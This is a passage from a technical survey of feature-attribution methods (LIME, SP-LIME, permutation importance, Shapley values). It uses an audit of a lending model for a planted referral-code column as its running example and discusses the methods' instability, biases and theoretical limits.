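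LIME's default kernel for tables is wide. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, a copy's weight depends on how many columns have moved to a different bin, and a copy in which every column has moved still has about half the weight of an unchanged one. Default LIME is therefore much less local than its name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this default satisfactory, partly because all the scores shrink to zero when the kernel is very narrow. At widths between these, a score can change sign. When they varied the width for a nonlinear model of wine data, a feature that seemed to raise the prediction at one width seemed to lower it at another.

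Newer work has not settled the question. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the width as hard to tune when there are many features, and reports that LIME did poorly at finding the locally important features of a model that follows different rules in different regions. An auditor can at least compute the scores for both models at the same set of widths and check whether the referral code stands out at every width.

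### When LIME recovers the model and when it misses a feature

A linear model is a good test for LIME because its coefficients show how it uses each feature. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that, with enough samples, LIME's score for each feature of a linear model is proportional to the feature's true coefficient. A feature the model doesn't use gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise.

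However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. One experiment used the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten features. With a kernel width of 1 and 10,000 samples, LIME gave about 11.4 to the first feature, −4.1 to the second and roughly zero to the other eight. These were the right two features, but their scores differed almost threefold in size, although the model uses them equally. When the researchers changed the width to 0.53, the second feature's score vanished. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

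That analysis used a simplified version of LIME. Their later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the default software and finds that for linear models the scores depend on the bins but not on the kernel width. A feature's score is its true coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the applicant's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages.

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 and its values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and an applicant in the third bin gets a score of 3.3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and an applicant in the middle bin gets a score of zero, however large the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in an experiment where changing from four bins to five brought all the scores close to zero.

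The default of four bins is not always safe either. Incomes are usually skewed. If the copies' incomes in the four bins averaged 20, 35, 50 and 95, income would score zero for everyone in the third bin, because the other three averages also have a mean of 50. The referral code has only two values, so it does not need binning, but binning could hide a planted signal in a numerical column.

Like the Shapley value, the default method is additive, so an auditor can subtract the baseline scores from the candidate scores if both use the same copies and weights. Capping the list at K features removes this property. If the list is capped at ten and the code ranks eleventh in one model and tenth in the other, its score will be zero for the first and nonzero for the second, even if its influence barely differs between them.

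Theory for other kinds of data is more limited. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds the same for linear models and simple shape detectors. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's bins can produce misleading scores when the model is a larger tree.

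### Repeated runs can disagree

LIME's copies are random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. In the income example with s = 5, only 2.3% of the copies fall below the cutoff of 50. The slope of 0.011 has a standard error of about 0.006 with 100 copies and about 0.0009 with 5,000. With 100 copies, one run out of ten has no copy below the cutoff, so its slope is exactly zero.

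More features and a narrower kernel make this worse. In a table with 20 columns and four bins per column, a copy shares the applicant's bin in about five columns. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula with a width of 0.5, each additional differing column cuts a copy's weight by a factor of seven. The regression would then typically have to estimate 21 coefficients with about 20 of the 5,000 copies carrying most of the weight. *GLIME* (2023) also found LIME unstable when the kernel was narrow.

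According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of the method, and repeated runs can give conflicting results. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) calculated the stability of LIME explanations for four kinds of tree-based model on three business datasets. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.83, where higher is more stable, and were lower than the corresponding scores for SHAP. On a German credit dataset, a random forest scored 0.79 and LightGBM, which builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, scored 0.64. An auditor therefore can't assume that the number of samples needed for one type of model will be enough for another.

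LIME's instability matters most when the auditor is looking for a change in how a model behaves. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared explanations across datasets to detect such shifts. LIME performed similarly to SHAP but was much slower, and according to the study, its instability can cause both false alarms and missed shifts.

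An auditor can easily measure how much LIME's results vary between runs before relying on the scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME several times on the same image and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between every pair of runs, which is 1 when two runs rank the regions identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average over all pairs is the consistency score. Ten runs on one loan would give 45 pairs. Ranks ignore the size of the scores, so an auditor should also record how much the referral code's score varies.

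Of the 48 LIME variants that Knab and colleagues list, 20 aim to improve stability. They take different approaches:

- *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many copies a stable result requires.
- *OptiLIME* (2020) chooses the kernel width by trading off stability against how well the simple model fits.
- GLIME draws copies near the input in the first place, so fewer of them are wasted. It matched LIME's stability with fewer samples.
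- DLIME replaces random copies with similar rows from the training data. This removes the randomness, but *OptiLIME* notes that the fit can be poor where there are few such rows.

It is hard to say which LIME variant works best. Knab and colleagues found code for only about half of them, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

Fixing the random seed, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests, makes every run identical. This is useful for giving two models the same copies, but it hides the sampling error and doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Using more copies reduces the sampling error but doesn't affect the other two sources of uncertainty that *S-LIME* lists, which are the choice of settings and variation in the model itself.

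### The link to Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives the Shapley values if we remove the penalty Ω and replace π_x with the Shapley weighting. This version is called KernelSHAP. LIME's usual weights do not generally give the Shapley values, so its scores can lack properties such as efficiency.

Fitting a linear model to the eight coalitions from the earlier loan example, using LIME's kernel at σ = 1, gives 0.144 for income, −0.050 for debt and 0.244 for the referral code. The Shapley values were 0.13, −0.05 and 0.23. LIME's scores add up to 0.338, while the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average was 0.31.

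LIME gives a coalition less weight the more features it removes, so the coalition with no known features counts least, whereas KernelSHAP has to match the model's output for that coalition exactly. For comparing two models on a table, KernelSHAP leaves the auditor with fewer arbitrary settings, because it has no kernel width to choose and doesn't use bins, as the default LIME software for tables does. LIME is more convenient when a person will read the explanations, because it can limit each one to a few words or image regions.

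### Choosing a few explanations to represent a model

An auditor may have explanations for 1,000 loans and time to read only ten. Submodular pick, or SP-LIME, chooses which ones to read. Ribeiro and colleagues first give each feature j an overall importance

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

where W_ij is the feature's coefficient in explanation i. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. SP-LIME starts with no explanations and repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, meaning that an explanation adds less coverage when the set already contains similar ones. Because of this property, the procedure always achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

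Suppose each explanation lists two features: income and debt for 900 loans, and income and the referral code for the other 100. If the coefficients are 0.1 for income and debt and 0.2 for the code, the importances are 10 for income, 9.5 for debt and 4.5 for the code. SP-LIME first picks a loan explained by income and debt, then one explained by income and the code, because another loan of the first kind would add no new features. Two loans picked at random would include one with the code 19% of the time.

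Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on online posts about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on the original posts learned to use words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. The first classifier did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). For each combination of methods, 100 people without machine-learning expertise saw explanations of six posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the second classifier, and were better at it when SP-LIME selected the posts than when the posts were selected at random.

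In a follow-up, participants looked at ten explanations and marked words for removal, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, participants using SP-LIME had removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 for random selection, and their classifiers did better on the websites. An auditor could use the same procedure to list suspicious columns, although these participants had an easy task because "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with religion. A column called "referral code" might look legitimate to someone who did not know the lender's records.

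If SP-LIME picks a loan in which the referral code has a large and stable coefficient, the auditor has evidence that the model uses the code for some applicants. To estimate how many, the auditor needs the full set of explanations, because SP-LIME chooses for variety. In the example, the code appears in half of the selected explanations but only a tenth of all explanations.

The model may still use the code even if the code doesn't appear in the picks. The code could rank just below the cutoff in every explanation, or matter only for a kind of applicant missing from the reference rows. SP-LIME also needs short explanations, because coverage counts any non-zero coefficient. If every explanation lists all three columns of the loan table, a single loan covers all three and the choice of a second is arbitrary.

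## Permutation importance: shuffling one input and measuring the damage

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles one column of the data and leaves everything else unchanged. The shuffled column has the same distribution of values, but they are in the wrong rows, so they carry no information about the label. If the model relied on the column, its predictions get worse.

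*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows. Breiman shuffled a column among the rows left out of each tree's sample and recorded how much the error rate rose. In one test, the forest classified 435 members of Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that issue had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

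Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, generalised the method to any model under the name "model reliance". The auditor does the following:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the reference rows.
2. Shuffle one column's values among those rows.
3. Compute the same model's loss on the shuffled table.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

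Fisher and colleagues mostly divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, so a score of 1 means no reliance and a score of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. The scores below are differences because a ratio also depends on the model's loss before shuffling, which complicates comparisons between models.

The earlier model that uses only the referral code predicts a 0.7 chance of repayment for code 1 and 0.3 for code 0. The table shows one shuffle on four of the partner's loans.

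| Loan | Outcome | Code | Squared error | Shuffled code | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | repaid | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | defaulted | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.49 |
| D | defaulted | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.09 | | 0.29 |

The error rises by 0.20. Another shuffle might leave every code where it started, for a rise of 0, or reverse them all, for a rise of 0.40, so the auditor repeats the procedure. To remove the randomness, Fisher and colleagues give each row the column value of every other row in turn. With 1,000 rows, that takes 999,000 predictions. A yes-or-no column needs only 2,000 predictions, because each row has two possible versions.

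### Shuffling a column is not the same as removing it

The model stays the same throughout. A common alternative is to delete the column, train a new model and compare the two models' losses. Fisher and colleagues call this "algorithm reliance" and point out that it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the column, because the result depends on both.

Suppose the candidate model relies heavily on the referral code, and the file also has a branch number that carries the same information. If the lender deletes the referral code and retrains, the new model can use the branch number and predict just as well. The referral code then scores about zero, even though the original model relied on it. Retraining tests only whether the lender could do without the column. It also takes more computation, since a table with 20 columns requires training 20 extra models.

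### Why clean rows hide a planted column

A short calculation shows that the score depends on the reference rows as well as on the model. Let the model be

f = γR + g(X)

where R is the referral code, γ is the weight the model gives it, and g(X) is the contribution of all the other features. Write u = y − g(X) for the part of the label that g(X) leaves unexplained. The average squared loss is E(u − γR)² before the shuffle and E(u − γR′)² after it, where R′ is the shuffled code. When we expand the squares, the terms in u² and R² are the same in both, because shuffling doesn't change the values in the column. Only the cross terms differ, and since R′ is independent of u, we get

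score = 2γE[uR] − 2γE[u]E[R] = 2γ·Cov(R, u)

If the code is also independent of the other features, its covariance with g(X) is zero, which leaves

score = 2γ·Cov(R, y)

Fisher and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the features to be correlated.

The model in the example has γ = 0.4. In the partner's rows, half the loans have code 1, half are repaid, and the code matches the outcome 95% of the time, so the covariance is 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225 and the score is 0.18. In the lender's own rows, the covariance is zero, so the score is zero however large γ is.

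This holds for any model and loss function, not only for additive models. If the code is independent of the label and of every other feature, shuffling it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected loss stays the same. An auditor who computes permutation importance only on clean data will therefore miss the kind of column the audit is meant to find.

SAGE gave the same model a score of −0.04 on the lender's rows. It compares the model's loss with the loss when the code is withheld, whereas permutation importance replaces one uninformative code with another.

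In practice, the score on clean rows will not be exactly zero, because chance alone gives it a standard error of about 0.006 with 1,000 of the lender's loans. It can also be clearly negative if the column is related to the label in the opposite direction from the one the model learned. Someone who treats negative scores as zero would overlook a model that relies on the column and performs worse as a result.

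### Measuring changed predictions instead of added errors

One remedy is to ignore the labels and measure how far the shuffle moves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues note that earlier work by Datta and others used a measure of this kind. A common form is half the average squared change:

τ′ = ½·E[f(R′, X) − f(R, X)]²

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this index is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. For the additive model, the index equals γ²·Var(R), a formula that doesn't include y.

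| Reference rows | Rise in loss | Index of prediction change |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's loans | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Lender's loans | 0 | 0.04 |

A model that ignores the code would score zero in all four cells. A large change in predictions with no rise in loss, as in the bottom row, means that the model relies on a column that doesn't help it predict outcomes for these applicants. The auditor needs both measures because shuffling a legitimate column, such as income, would also change the predictions.

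### Two copies of the same column

Breiman noticed that when two columns carry the same information, a forest uses both, so shuffling either one raises the error. But once the forest has one of them, adding the other doesn't reduce the error. In a diabetes dataset, the eighth variable scored as important for this reason, although it added nothing once the second variable was in the model.

For linear models, we can calculate the effect. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that when least squares has fitted the model to the same rows, a feature with weight β has an expected score, per row, of

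2β²·Var(x)

Because the weight is squared, a feature with half the weight gets a quarter of the score.

Suppose the partner's file contains the referral code twice, and a least-squares model trained on those two columns splits its weight equally. It predicts 0.05 when both codes are 0 and 0.95 when both are 1. The rises in squared error are:

| Procedure | One copy | Both copies together |
|---|---|---|
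| Shuffle | 0.101 | 0.405 |
| Remove and retrain | 0 | 0.203 |

Shuffling one copy gives a quarter of the full score, because the model still gets the correct value from the intact copy. Removing one copy and retraining gives zero, because the new model moves all its weight to the other. With ten copies, shuffling one would give only a hundredth of the full score, whereas its Shapley value would be a tenth of the total. Duplicating an input therefore lowers each copy's permutation importance more than its Shapley value.

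Shuffling the copies together restores the full score if the auditor moves each pair of values as a unit. Shuffling both columns independently gives only three quarters of it, because the two wrong values partly cancel. Hooker and Mentch consider testing pairs jointly, with retraining, the most reliable check they know of, and note that the joint score cannot be worked out from single-column scores. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, so an auditor would normally start with the most closely related columns.

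### Rows that could not exist

A more common criticism concerns columns that are related but not identical. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant as often as women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the predictions for those rows depend on how that type of model extrapolates, yet they count fully towards the score.

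To show that this distorts the results, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the label was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 2,000 rows, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all the features correctly, as did the forests and networks when no features were correlated.

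A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The label depended only on x1, but x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with it, so the training points lay close to a diagonal line. Shuffling x2 scattered the points over the whole square. In the corners that had no training points, each tree uses the prediction from a nearby part of the diagonal, and some trees select that part by splitting on x2. Changing x2 therefore changes the forest's prediction, although x2 has no effect on the label.

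In neural networks, the main problem was variance. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data, the networks' predictions differed much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. In an audit, part of the difference between a baseline and a candidate model could therefore come from arbitrary behaviour where neither had any data.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) had already traced the bias in forests to two causes. Trees tend to select correlated features when choosing splits, and the shuffle then gives those features a further advantage.

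### Shuffling only among similar rows

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a column only among rows with similar values in the related columns. To score income, for example, the auditor would swap incomes only between applicants with similar debts. Fisher and colleagues define a version for any model. When exact matches are rare, they suggest predicting the column from the other features and shuffling only the prediction errors between rows.

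The conditional score measures how much the model depends on information that only this column provides. In a linear model, it is proportional to the variance left in the column once the other columns are known. If the referral code had a correlation of 0.8 with the other features, its conditional score would be 36% of the ordinary score. If the file contained an exact copy of the code, the conditional score would be zero. Anyone who planted a column could hide it from conditional scoring by making another column predict it.

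*Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) added a threshold that makes the score more or less conditional, and an auditor would have to set it the same way for both models. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) reports simulations in which ordinary permutation inflated the scores of correlated features and, when the trees could choose between several features at each split, conditional permutation inflated those of uncorrelated ones. Neither result matched the way the researchers had generated the data.

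Hooker and Mentch prefer methods that train a new model. One is to shuffle the column in the training data, retrain, and compare the new model's accuracy with the original's, so that neither model has to predict for impossible rows. When they applied this to hourly bicycle rentals, temperature fell from one of the more important features to one of the less important. In the 2021 version of their paper, written with Zhou, they argue that variable importance "requires at least one more model". But the extra model can compensate for the lost column, which is the same problem as in the branch-number example.

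*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) checks whether ordinary permutation scores are good enough before an auditor turns to a method that needs more computation. Each tree in a forest bases its prediction on the training rows in one leaf, so *TRIP* measures the average distance between a shuffled row and the training rows behind its prediction. A large distance means that the forest is extrapolating. For comparison, *TRIP* adds a column of random numbers before training and shuffles that too. A low p-value indicates that shuffling the real column moved rows further from the data than shuffling the random one.

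In simulations with 500 rows, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, and their ordinary scores were much higher than their conditional ones. Independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely determine each other's size. It stopped working on tables with many columns, where all the distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc treated conditional scores as the truth, so a low p-value indicates that the two kinds of score may differ, but not which one an auditor should use.

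Borgonovo and colleagues proposed three replacements for the ordinary shuffle:

- GCMR converts every column to a bell curve by rank, predicts one column from the others, shuffles the prediction errors and converts the result back. New values can never fall outside the column's original range.
- GKnock makes the same conversion but replaces the column with a "knockoff", an artificial column that has the same relationships with the other features.
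- The ALE indices divide a column into short intervals and move each row only to the edges of its own interval.

They first repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Under the conditional definition, the true score of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. GCMR and GKnock came close to these scores for linear models and neural networks, with more scatter for forests. One of the ALE indices was far off, and the other gave the two correlated features the same score as three of the independent features. That is wrong by the conditional definition, but it fairly describes a model that gives all five the same weight.

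One regression was trained on 506 rows of Boston housing data, with terms for every pair of features. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of house values was 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled rows than if it had predicted the average value for every house. The increase was 0.72 with GCMR and 54 with GKnock, so the result depended heavily on the choice of restriction. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

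SHAP had similar trouble with this regression. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, it gave the tax rate a score of 448, because the calculation included feature combinations for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000.

Both GCMR and GKnock guarantee that the new rows follow the original distribution only if the relationships between the columns follow a bell-curve model after the conversion. A column of 0s and 1s, such as the referral code, does not fit this assumption well because thousands of rows share the same rank.

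### Is behaviour on unreal rows a fair test?

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) give a good reply to this criticism in *DEPICT*. They accept that permutation importance can mislead people who want to learn how features relate to the label in the world. But if a model relies on only one of two highly correlated features, shuffling will show which one. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, likewise calls high scores for correlated features with no effect of their own "not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance.

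The reply is convincing when the unusual rows can occur after deployment, as with the lender's low-income applicants who have code 1. It is less convincing for the housing regression, whose enormous errors came from neighbourhoods that do not exist. That model does use ZN, but ZN has little effect on its predictions for real houses.

An auditor can tell these cases apart by plotting the distribution of predictions before and after the shuffle, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. In their housing example, the ordinary shuffle produced a long tail of extreme values, which GCMR removed. If the predictions stay in a plausible range and the shuffled rows describe people who could apply, extrapolation is not a good reason to dismiss the score.

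The problem also disappears when the column is independent of the other features in the reference rows, because ordinary and conditional permutation then give the same result. The referral code is independent in this way in the lender's own records, so shuffling it there doesn't create unrealistic applicants, and the change in predictions can reveal the model's use of the code.

### Shuffling what is in a picture

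Shuffling a column makes sense for a table, but shuffling one pixel across a set of photographs would reveal very little, so Jabbour and colleagues shuffle the captions instead. To test whether a model relies on chairs, they shuffle mentions of a chair among the captions, use an image generator to make new pictures from the results, and measure how much the model's performance drops.

They tested this on pictures of coloured shapes, using 100 models with known weights for each shape. The scores correlated at 0.92 with the true weights, compared with 0.73 for LIME and 0.08 for GradCAM, a method that produces heatmaps. LIME and GradCAM explain one picture at a time, so the researchers had to convert their results into overall scores, which may have put both methods at a disadvantage.

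The method works only if the model performs about as well on generated pictures as on real ones, and if changing one object doesn't change the others. Jabbour and colleagues check both conditions. An auditor also has to name the suspicious object in advance, because the method cannot score something that no caption mentions.

### Chance, and which rows to use

The reference rows are a sample, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. Fisher and colleagues show that their all-pairs estimates of the two losses are unbiased and approximately normal in large samples, so an auditor can put a confidence interval around the score. The interval applies to one fixed model and does not cover how the score would vary if the model were retrained.

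A significance test of whether the rise in loss is above zero checks whether the column helps the model on these rows, so a planted column will usually fail it on clean data. Conditional tests can miss a column for a different reason. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes one by Watson and Wright, which uses knockoffs to test whether features improve accuracy beyond what other features already provide. A duplicated code would fail this test even if the model used it heavily. With enough rows, even trivial reliance becomes statistically significant, so the size of the score matters more than its p-value.

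Measuring importance on the training rows can make useless columns look important. By Hooker and Mentch's formula, a column's expected score in a least-squares model is never negative on those rows, so even a column of pure noise appears to help. With 100 training rows, its score would average about 2% of the variance of the label noise. Flexible models can memorise much more, and a column of customer numbers might score highly because the model has learned individual customers. On new rows, a useless column's expected score is zero.

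Breiman avoided this by scoring each tree on rows it had not seen. Fisher and colleagues prove that training rows can be adequate if there are enough of them and the class of models is simple enough, but a large neural network may be too flexible for that guarantee to help much. Held-out rows are the safer choice, and the referral code will still get a large score on them if they come from the partner's file.

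## What the scores do and do not say about a model

More computation would remove the sampling noise in LIME and SHAP, but several objections would remain. Any method that gives each feature one number discards most of what the model does, and researchers disagree about what that number should measure. The number also depends on who prepared the data and who controls the model.

### One number for a whole function

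Suppose two models predict repayment from income alone, and the background data contains four incomes, in thousands, in equal numbers.

| Income | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For an applicant earning 60, income has a Shapley value of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 in both models. If the applicant earned 80 instead, the prediction would rise to 0.9 in model A and fall to 0.3 in model B. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it.

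*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) proves a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, two properties of Shapley values also known as efficiency and additivity. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores do not generally add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

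When a model has one input, completeness alone fixes that input's SHAP score as the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. When a model sums a separate function of each input, SHAP scores each input in the same way, as its function's value minus that function's average. In both cases, the score does not depend on whether the function is rising or falling at the input's value.

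The theorem treats reading a score as a test, for example of whether a slightly higher income would raise the prediction. The test's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the true answer is no. For a coin toss, both are 0.5, so they add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test using only the scores can guarantee a higher total. The two income models show why. Any rule for reading a score of +0.2 must give the same answer for both, so if it is right about model A, it is wrong about model B.

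The same limit also applies to deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature and to recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change.

The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and offset that behaviour elsewhere, so that the average stays the same. It also requires background data outside the applicant's immediate neighbourhood, where the offset can occur. Neural networks are easily flexible enough, but a linear regression is not, because its slope is the same everywhere. If an applicant earns more than average and income has a positive score, its slope for income must be positive. A rule that predictions may never fall as income rises would also exclude model B.

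The theorem proves that misleading pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces them. It also concerns only the scores for one input. Scores for applicants at many income levels would distinguish model A from model B, because at an income of 40, income would score −0.2 in model A and +0.4 in model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They found that repeated model evaluations could outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. To find out whether the candidate model uses the referral code, the auditor can change the code in each reference row, leave the other columns alone and record how the prediction changes. But the auditor has to suspect the code first, and a table with hundreds of columns has too many combinations to check one by one, so attribution scores are useful for choosing which columns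 to query.

Kumar and colleagues made a broader case against Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They argued that fixing the mathematical problems, such as the choice between marginal and conditional averages, introduces further complications, including the need for causal reasoning. They also argued that the scores don't suit the purposes for which people want explanations.

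Additive scores can describe multiplication poorly. Suppose a model multiplies three independent inputs, each with an average of zero. The average prediction stays at zero until all three values are known, so each input gets exactly a third of the prediction, whether its own value is 0.1 or 10. These are correct Shapley values, but they don't show that none of the inputs has any effect alone.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem suggests, since its own impossibility result needs only very simple functions and a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In the multiplication example, one score for all three inputs would describe the model better than three scores of a third each. The auditor then has to find the right groups among very many possible ones.

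### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

A different objection is that Shapley values can conflict with a logical account of why a model made a prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. They define an explanation as a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

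One of their examples has three features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs x2 when x1 is 1, and x3 when x1 is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Knowing that x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is enough to determine this output, so x3 is irrelevant. But if all eight possible inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for x1, −0.375 for x2 and +0.125 for x3. x3 gets a nonzero score because the calculation includes coalitions in which x1 is unknown, where learning that x3 is 1 raises the average output.

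The irrelevant feature still has the smallest score in that example, but an irrelevant feature can also have the largest, as a small lending model shows. The table gives the model's predicted chance of repayment for four kinds of applicant, which are equally common in the background data.

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Code 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For an applicant with code 1 and a high income, the code alone determines the prediction of 0.7, so income is irrelevant by the logical definition. The average prediction is 0.6, so learning the code first raises it by 0.1. Applicants with a high income average 0.8, so learning the code after income lowers the prediction by 0.1. The two changes average to 0, which is the code's score. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is +0.1.

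*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva found that such conflicts were "not at all uncommon" among the functions they examined. The conflicts appear in exact Shapley values, so they are not caused by sampling error.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is for. The logical definition identifies the feature values that guarantee this prediction. The Shapley value divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features, so it also reflects how the model treats other applicants, and income does affect how it treats those with code 0. A defender of Shapley values can reasonably reply that they were never meant to identify feature values that guarantee a prediction.

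For an audit, the zero is still a serious problem, because the model relies on the code and this applicant's score does not show it. Scoring everyone does show it, since the code's scores across the four kinds of applicant are 0, +0.2, 0 and −0.2, with a mean absolute value of 0.1. More generally, if the columns are independent and the reference rows cover every combination of values, a column's exact marginal Shapley values are zero for every row only if the model ignores that column. Zero scores for a few applicants are therefore not enough to clear a column.

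In a later paper from the same group, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva attribute the conflicts to the choice of game, not to the Shapley formula. The game is a function v(S), usually the model's average prediction with the features in S held fixed. They propose several replacements for this function and report that these avoid all the known unsatisfactory cases.

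*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement based on how game theorists measure voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses. A set of features has a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. In the lending example, the code then scores 1 and income scores 0. In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 score 0.5 each and x3 scores 0.

These corrected scores also depend on choices. When a model outputs numbers, Létoffé and colleagues treat two predictions as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, a high income also becomes sufficient in the lending example, because it guarantees a prediction of 0.7 or 0.9, and income and the code then score 0.5 each. The definition of sufficiency also counts every combination of values, including ones that could never occur, so the problem of unrealistic rows returns. An auditor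 could reasonably compute both kinds of score for a small model, but the ordinary Shapley value, summarised over many rows, remains more practical for a first search.

### The same column in a different encoding

An attribution score applies to a column as it is encoded in the data. Age, for example, can be a number, one of five age groups, or a yes-or-no answer to whether a person is over 50. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices affect SHAP explanations, using US census survey data from Virginia. One dataset covered 46,144 people and was used to predict whether each earned more than $50,000. The other covered 25,524 people and was used to predict who had public health insurance.

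In one set of experiments, researchers divided age into groups, trained a new model on the grouped data and ranked the features again. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 positions in the ranking. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five positions. With more groups, age generally became more important, because finer groups preserve more of the original information.

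The model trained on two age groups was a different model and cannot distinguish a 30-year-old from a 45-year-old in the same group, so the lower score may correctly describe it. But a difference between models cannot explain the results of the researchers' other experiments, in which the model stayed the same and only the data given to SHAP changed. For one person, age fell from first place to fifth after the researchers divided ages into 12 groups of equal width and used the median age in each group.

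A made-up model that uses only age illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts 0.2 at age 30, 0.5 at 40 and 0.8 at 50, and the background data contains people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50.

| | Raw ages | Under 50 replaced by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction used for the 30-year-old | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average over the background data | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Score for age | −0.3 | −0.075 |

The score shrinks to a quarter of its size because the calculation now explains the prediction for someone aged 40 instead of the prediction for the 30-year-old.

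Recoding race had similar effects. The original data had one column per racial category, and Hwang and colleagues added the scores of these columns together to measure the effect of race as a whole. Merging categories lowered this total, and in the health insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category brought it close to zero. They suggest that being White was a strong signal by itself and that the merger diluted it.

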